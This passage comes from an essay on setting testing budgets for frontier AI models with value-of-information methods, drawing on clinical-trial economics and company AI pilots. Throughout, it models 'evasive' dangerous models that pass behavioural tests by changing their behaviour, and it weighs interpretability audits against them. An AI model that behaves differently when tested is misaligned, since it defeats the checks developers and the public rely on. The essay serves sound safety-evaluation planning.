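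This is why METR wanted developers to test models before widespread internal use. If a fifth of the loss from a dangerous model occurs before release, testing before internal use raises the test's value from about $270m to $350m. This assumes that the test is just as accurate at that point and that the developer also keeps flagged models out of internal use.

### What delay costs, and what it can buy

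Suppose the model in the running example earns its $1bn evenly over a year, after which a newer model replaces it. Each month of delay then costs a twelfth of the gain from every safe model the developer releases. If the developer would otherwise release to everyone and learn nothing afterward, the test is worth running even if it delays release by about four and a half months. If the developer would otherwise use the staged release described above, the test is worth a delay of at most about two weeks. Developers who plan to watch early users closely therefore have a reasonable case for short tests, unless the first stage could itself cause a large share of the loss.

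Rivals can reduce the value of testing before release. Suppose there is a 50% chance that, if the developer holds back a dangerous model, a rival will release one that causes the same loss. Holding the model back then prevents only half of the expected loss, so the value of the test falls from $350m to about $150m. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) gives an example of a rival stepping in. The US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute with Anthropic, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

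Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI slowed Astra, Anthropic said its own most capable models did not need a pause if it followed its planned safeguards. A company that waits alone can lose customers and influence over how others develop AI. But this is a weaker reason not to wait if rivals' models would be safer, or if rivals would slow down too.

The best argument for delay despite these costs is that developers can use the time to build safeguards as well as to learn. In the running example, immediate release without tests or safeguards is worth $490m. If two months' work produces safeguards that keep 90% of the gain and remove 90% of the harm, releasing the model with them is worth about $690m after subtracting two months of lost earnings.

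Gan estimates what a much longer delay could achieve during a period of rapid AI progress. In one plan, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops its models at the pace it originally planned. Computing power quadruples each year in this scenario, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power to keep that pace, instead of half. It can put the rest into safety.

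Under this plan the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, but they receive nothing in the first two, and few companies could survive two years without revenue. If safety research is as productive as Gan's central estimate, the plan of this type that loses customers the least value begins with 7.5 months of safety research, and they lose 4.1% of the five-year value. Like Gan's other figures, these rest on forecasters' judgments, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

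## Setting a testing budget

To set a budget, a developer has to combine response rates, shared misses, evasion and costs, because each changes what the others are worth. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Name the decision, and say what the developer would do without a test. In the running example, the test is worth $350m if the alternative is an immediate full release, but only $36m if it is a staged release to 1% of users first.
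2. Set a range of priors instead of a single one.
3. Compute the EVPI for each prior. If it is below the cost of the cheapest test, stop there.
4. Rank the separate uncertainties by what resolving each one alone would be worth.
5. Compute the EVSI of each test, given the tests already bought. Check combinations as well as single tests.
6. Multiply by the response probability, and treat raising that probability as a purchase that competes with the tests.
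7. Subtract the full costs, including delay and possible accidents.
8. Buy whatever has the largest net value, then recalculate. Stop when no remaining test or combination has a positive net value.

Step 4 uses the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI), which Iskandar defines in the same way as the EVPI, except that the decision-maker learns only one part of the truth, φ:

EVPPI = E over φ of [ max over a of E[ U(a, θ) given φ ] ] − max over a of E[ U(a, θ) ].

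A test that bears on only one uncertainty is worth at most the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) for that uncertainty. Suppose 30% of dangerous models are evasive, meaning they pass behavioural tests by changing their behaviour. With the usual prior of 1%, learning for certain whether a model is dangerous but not evasive is worth 70% of $500m, or $350m. Learning for certain whether it is dangerous and evasive is worth the other $150m.

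The ranking can mislead a developer who would hold back an untested model. At a prior of 5%, resolving only the ordinary danger is worth $200m. Resolving only the evasive danger is worth nothing, because the remaining ordinary danger is enough to justify holding the model back. Resolving both is worth $950m, which is why step 5 includes combinations.

### One case worked through

The developer in the running example has a prior of 1% and a loss of $50bn. Of every 100 dangerous models, 30 are evasive, and the first test suite catches 80% of the other 70. The developer acts on half of the suite's flags, chosen at random.

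The first suite catches 56 of the 100 dangerous models and flags 5% of safe ones. Its expected value of sample information (EVSI) is 56% × $500m − 5% × $990m = $230.5m, half of which is about $115m.

The first suite misses 44 dangerous models, but 30 of them are evasive and will also pass a second suite of the same kind. The second suite catches 80% of the other 14, which is worth $56m per model tested. It also flags 5% of the safe models that the first suite cleared, which costs $47m per model tested. The difference is $9m, and half of that is about $4.5m.

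**An interpretability audit.** Suppose auditors examine only the models that the first suite cleared. They catch half of the evasive models and none of the other 14 dangerous ones, and they wrongly flag 5% of the safe ones. Catching 15 more dangerous models is worth $75m, and the false alarms again cost $47m. The difference is $28m, and half of that is $14m.

If the developer raises its response probability (the share of flags it acts on) from 50% to 90%, it gains 40% of $230.5m, or about $92m, without running another test.

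These purchases also affect each other's value. Once the developer acts on 90% of its flags, the audit adds $25m instead of $14m, and the second suite adds $8m instead of $4.5m.

Costs can then reverse a decision. Suppose the first suite costs $4m and delays the launch by two weeks, and the audit costs $2m and adds another week. At the earlier rate of $1bn a year, each week of delay costs roughly $18m.

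| Purchase | Value | Direct cost | Cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First suite | $115m | $4m | $37m | $74m |
| Audit, if the developer acts on 50% of flags | $14m | $2m | $18m | −$6m |
| Audit, if the developer acts on 90% of flags | $25m | $2m | $17m | $6m |

The developer should therefore improve its response first, then commission the audit. If the auditors could work while the first suite was running, they would have to examine every model, not just the ones it cleared. But the audit would add no delay and would be worth buying either way.

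### Where the ranking changes

The next table changes one input at a time. All values are before costs, and the last three columns show the value each purchase adds to the first suite.

| Case | First suite | Second suite | Audit | Acting on 90% of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $115m | $4.5m | $14m | $92m |
| Prior of 0.5% | $45m | $9.6m | $0 | $36m |
| Prior of 1.5% | $185m | $19m | $33m | $148m |
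| Loss of $25bn | $45m | $9.5m | $0 | $36m |
| Loss of $90bn | $227m | $27m | $44m | $182m |
| No evasive models | $175m | $16m | $0 | $140m |
| 50% evasive | $75m | $3.5m | $39m | $60m |
| 70% evasive | $35m | $12m | $64m | $28m |

Acting on more flags is the best addition in every row but the last. The audit becomes the better addition once more than about 57% of dangerous models are evasive, because the first suite then produces few flags worth acting on.

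The choice between a second suite and an audit is much more sensitive to the assumptions. The second suite is better if the prior is below about 0.72%, if the loss is below about $36bn, or if fewer than about 24% of dangerous models are evasive. All three thresholds are close enough to the base case that a reasonable person could prefer either option.

The second suite adds so little value in the base case partly by coincidence. A model that only one suite flags has a 2.3% chance of being dangerous, barely above the break-even level of 1.96%, so holding it back is only slightly better than releasing it. When the stakes are lower, the developer should release such a model, and the second suite becomes useful for clearing models that the first flagged by mistake.

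At a prior of 5%, the developer would hold an untested model, and neither the suite nor the audit is worth anything alone. Together they are worth $132m, because a model that passes both is just safe enough to release. This figure assumes that the developer holds every flagged model. If it released half of them, it would be $709m worse off per model than if it had held every model without testing. Multiplying the value of testing by the response probability therefore works only for a developer that would otherwise release untested models.

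### Stopping by value or by precision

The procedure determines which tests to run, but testers also have to decide how many times to repeat each one. They usually fix the number in advance. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a free tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that ends a test once the result is precise enough.

While a test runs, optstop repeatedly calculates a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true score. It uses 97% intervals by default. In the main experiment, it stopped testing when the interval was less than five percentage points wide or when further trials were barely narrowing it. It applies these rules to repeated attempts at one task and to a whole group of tasks.

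Pilditch tested the early-stopping tool in nine settings, one for each combination of three kinds of scoring and three levels of performance (low, middling and high). Each setting had about 200 tasks, with ten attempts per task. The tool would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials, and in one setting it needed only 54 of 2,000. The scores at the stopping point differed from the full scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. The savings would be smaller for a test with fewer planned trials.

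Rare successes need more caution, because when a model has failed every attempt so far, a success rate near zero can look more certain than it is. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times its actual width, so it requires more data. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, because the lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately. Even an interval one percentage point wide can include a 1% success rate, which matters if an attacker can try many times.

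A rule based on value would often stop testing at a different point than a rule based on precision. Suppose a developer will hold any model that completes more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks. One model succeeds in 25 of its first 50 attempts. Its true rate is almost certainly above 20%, so more attempts would not change the decision, but narrowing the interval to five points would take about 1,900 attempts. Another model succeeds 19% of the time. After about 1,160 attempts, its interval is five points wide and a precision rule would end testing, but the decision is still open because the interval, 16.5% to 21.5%, includes the 20% threshold.

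Precision is a sensible goal when testers do not know who will use a score or for what, as with a published benchmark. For a release decision, the better questions are whether more trials could move the result across the threshold, and whether avoiding a mistake would justify running them. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) compared these two aims in designing evaluations of people who work with AI. With 8,000 measurements, a design aimed at the decision did about as well on the paper's measure of success as one aimed at general information (32.9% against 31.3%). With 20,000, it did much better (76.6% against 58.8%).

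A developer can also combine the two rules, choosing its tests by value and using optstop to make each one cheaper. AISI suggests that cautious testers first run the tool on finished evaluations, then have it report during a full run what it would have saved, and only then allow it to stop tests.

### Spreading tests across levels of danger

A developer that releases a series of models also has to decide how far ahead to test. It can concentrate on dangers that its current models might pose, or prepare for more severe ones. On the single scale of danger that Bova and colleagues use, if a model's true level is Y, the chance that the highest level the tests detect is no more than y is

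F(y) = exp( − ∫ r(u) du ), with the integral running from y to Y.

Here r(u) is the rate at which the tests detect danger at level u. If y is the threshold that matters, F(y) is the chance that the tests have missed the model crossing it. F(y) shrinks as the model moves further past the threshold, because more tests could then reveal the danger, but only across levels that the tests cover.

Suppose that the threshold is at level 5, and that a well-tested level has a detection rate of 0.5 and a neglected one a rate of 0.1. The formula gives these chances of having missed the crossing:

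| Where the developer tests well | When danger reaches level 6 | When danger reaches level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At every level | 61% | 8% |
| Only up to level 6 | 61% | 41% |
| Only above level 6 | 90% | 12% |

Bova and colleagues advise splitting a fixed testing budget between tests near the estimated frontier and tests for more severe dangers. A developer that tests only near the frontier may never notice that a model has gone far beyond the threshold. If it tests only for severe dangers, it will probably notice eventually, but later and without having seen an upward trend that could have helped it prepare.

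Their formula can guide how to distribute a testing budget, but not how large to make it. They explain that the detection rates are hard to infer from real evaluations, which usually report how often a model completed certain tasks, not how likely those tests are to reveal a given level of danger. Real dangers also differ in kind, and a model can be advanced in hacking but not in biology.

### How health economists fund trials

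Health economists have used these methods for decades. In *The irrelevance of inference*, Claxton (1999) argued that a health service should choose treatments by their expected value, not statistical significance, and pay for more research only if it is worth its cost.

Flight, Brennan and colleagues (2025), in *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials*, explain how to apply this while a trial is running. The analyst values a treatment for one patient as

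price of a year in good health × extra healthy years − extra cost,

and multiplies by the number of patients whom the decision will affect. In England, a treatment usually counts as good value if an extra year in good health costs less than £20,000 to £30,000. The trial should stop when the expected benefit of recruiting one more patient equals the cost of doing so.

*Cost-effective clinical trial design* applied such a rule retrospectively to ProFHER, a British trial of surgery for broken shoulders. The trial could have stopped with about 14% fewer patients and reached the same recommendation, saving about 5% of its budget. Across many resamplings of the data, the average saving was 13% of the budget, and 92% of the runs led to the same recommendation. This kind of analysis is still rare. *The performance of a Bayesian value-based sequential clinical trial design* says it is only the second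 published application of the underlying model to data from a real trial.

When the method was applied to penicillin allergy testing, the choice of what to measure affected a trial's estimated value far more than the number of participants did. *The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)* estimated the net value of a follow-on trial at several sizes. The best would have 840 participants, cost £1.85m and have a net value of £241.7m. A trial with 1,267 participants would have almost the same net value, £241.5m, but this would fall to £17.2m if the trial recorded only clinical outcomes, and not costs and quality of life.

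Health economists have also estimated the value of acting on findings. *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations* describes a framework by Fenwick and colleagues that compares paying for more research with paying to get doctors to use what is already known. It covers four situations, in which information and its uptake are each either perfect or at their current level, so that a funder can see which improvement is worth more. In the worked case above, perfect information with the current response would be worth $250m, while the current test suite with a perfect response would be worth $230.5m.

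Even in medicine, few funders base their decisions on such figures. *Approaches to prioritising research for clinical trial networks* found that more than two-thirds of the approaches it reviewed relied on interpretation and consensus, and only a small proportion were quantitative. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies* found no study that had calculated the expected value of sample information (EVSI) or the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS), so none had estimated the value of a specific piece of research.

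In *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018) estimated the value of nine proposed trials and gave the estimates to the committee that selects trials at SWOG, an American cancer research network. The estimates ranged from −$2.1bn to $16.5bn. The committee changed its scores for eight proposals, but did not switch any recommendation between approval and rejection. The proposal with the highest estimate had the worst initial score, which did not change.

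By the method's own standard, the estimates had no value for those nine decisions. They might have had some value under a fixed budget, because the order of the proposals changed. Carlson and colleagues also found that 42% of the committee members who answered their survey supported using such estimates in future, 41% were neutral and 17% disagreed.

### Company pilots of AI

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) applies the method to companies considering AI tools. Its framework, PilotGate, separates three decisions: what the tool may do during a pilot, whether to fund the pilot, and whether to expand the tool's use afterwards. It uses the EVPI as a ceiling on a pilot's value and the EVSI to judge each pilot.

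In one example, an AI agent issues refunds after a person approves each one. A pilot would cost $140,000 and has an expected value of sample information (EVSI) of about $335,000, but the company's risk rules forbid the planned expansion whatever the pilot finds. The EVSI calculation assumes that the company could choose to expand, so Srivastava recommends redesigning the plan before paying for a pilot. For a fully autonomous agent, a $200,000 live pilot can be rejected at the first step, because even perfect information would be worth only about $89,000.

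PilotGate also requires a company to ask whether evidence from a small pilot still applies at a larger scale. In another example, 1% of an agent's actions are unsafe and each one that gets through costs $200. At 300 cases a day, the expected loss is $219,000 a year, which is within the company's limit of $300,000 even with no controls. At 1,644 cases a day, it is $1.2m, so the controls must stop 75% of unsafe actions. The planned reviewers would stop only 31% because they cannot check enough cases, a problem the successful pilot would not have revealed.

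All the figures in these examples are synthetic, and Srivastava says the thresholds need testing in real organisations. The examples show that the calculation can catch a badly aimed experiment, but not that using it would improve companies' decisions.

### The inputs that AI lacks

A health economist starts with several numbers that a tester of frontier models does not have.

| Input | Clinical trial | Test of a frontier model |
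|---|---|---|
| Value of a better outcome | An official price for a year in good health | No agreed price for a catastrophe |
| Number of people affected | Yearly cases multiplied by years of use | Depends on attackers, rivals and later models |
| Prior | Often earlier trials of similar treatments | No record of comparable disasters |
| Reliability of the result | A statistical model of random sampling | Error rates mostly from models with planted flaws |
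| Response to the result | A public body that decides on adoption | Mostly the developer's own choice |

For some uses of AI, the cost of a failure is known, but nobody can look up the cost of a catastrophe. In software management tasks, for example, a failure costs the payout for the task. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) used this cost to calculate that better information about how well different models do these tasks was worth about $35,000.

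Researchers sometimes measure the value of further research without putting a price on it. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2*, which covers research on how to run trials, measures that value in extra participants recruited. It recommends more research on a recruitment method if the value is at least the median for all such methods, currently 4.71 per 1,000 participants. AI testers could similarly rank tests by how many more dangerous models each would catch for the same number of false alarms. This ranking would help them divide a budget but not set its size.

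### Do invented inputs give false precision?

A critic can fairly object that the $115m figure looks like a measurement but rests on guesses. A company could also choose guesses that produce the answer it wants. For example, it could pick a prior of 0.1%, which makes the first suite worthless and which no evidence clearly rules out. The audit's $14m value is just as sensitive to the guesses, and disappears if the false-alarm rate is 8% instead of 5%.

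A company that skips a test without calculating its value is still acting on a guess that the danger is too small, the test too weak or the cost too high, and outsiders cannot see which. They can dispute specific estimates only if the company writes them down and publishes them, preferably before it knows the results.

A range also shows the uncertainty better than a single figure. Iskandar suggests reporting how far a single prior might understate or overstate the value of testing. With priors from 0.5% to 1.5%, the first suite is worth between $45m and $185m, so the central estimate of $115m could be about $70m too low or too high. The suite costs $41m including delay, so it is worth buying across the whole range. The audit is worth between nothing and $33m and costs about $20m, so the calculation does not settle whether to buy it.

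The same method can show which guess is most worth replacing with research. Suppose the developer can afford the second suite or the audit, but not both, and thinks it equally likely that 10% or 50% of dangerous models are evasive. Without knowing which, it should choose the audit, for an average gain of $14m. If it could find out first, it would choose the second suite in one case and the audit in the other, for an average gain of about $26m. Research that settled the question would be worth the difference, about $12m, for this model alone, and more if the answer also applied to later models.

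The objection is strongest for dangers that the calculation leaves out. No range of priors covers a danger the analyst has not thought of, so a test for unknown dangers will look worthless beside a test for a listed one. A developer that follows the procedure strictly would cut open-ended red teaming first, although it is one of the few ways to find dangers missing from the list. The developer can avoid this by reserving part of the budget for open-ended searches before ranking the other tests, but how much to reserve is a matter of judgement.
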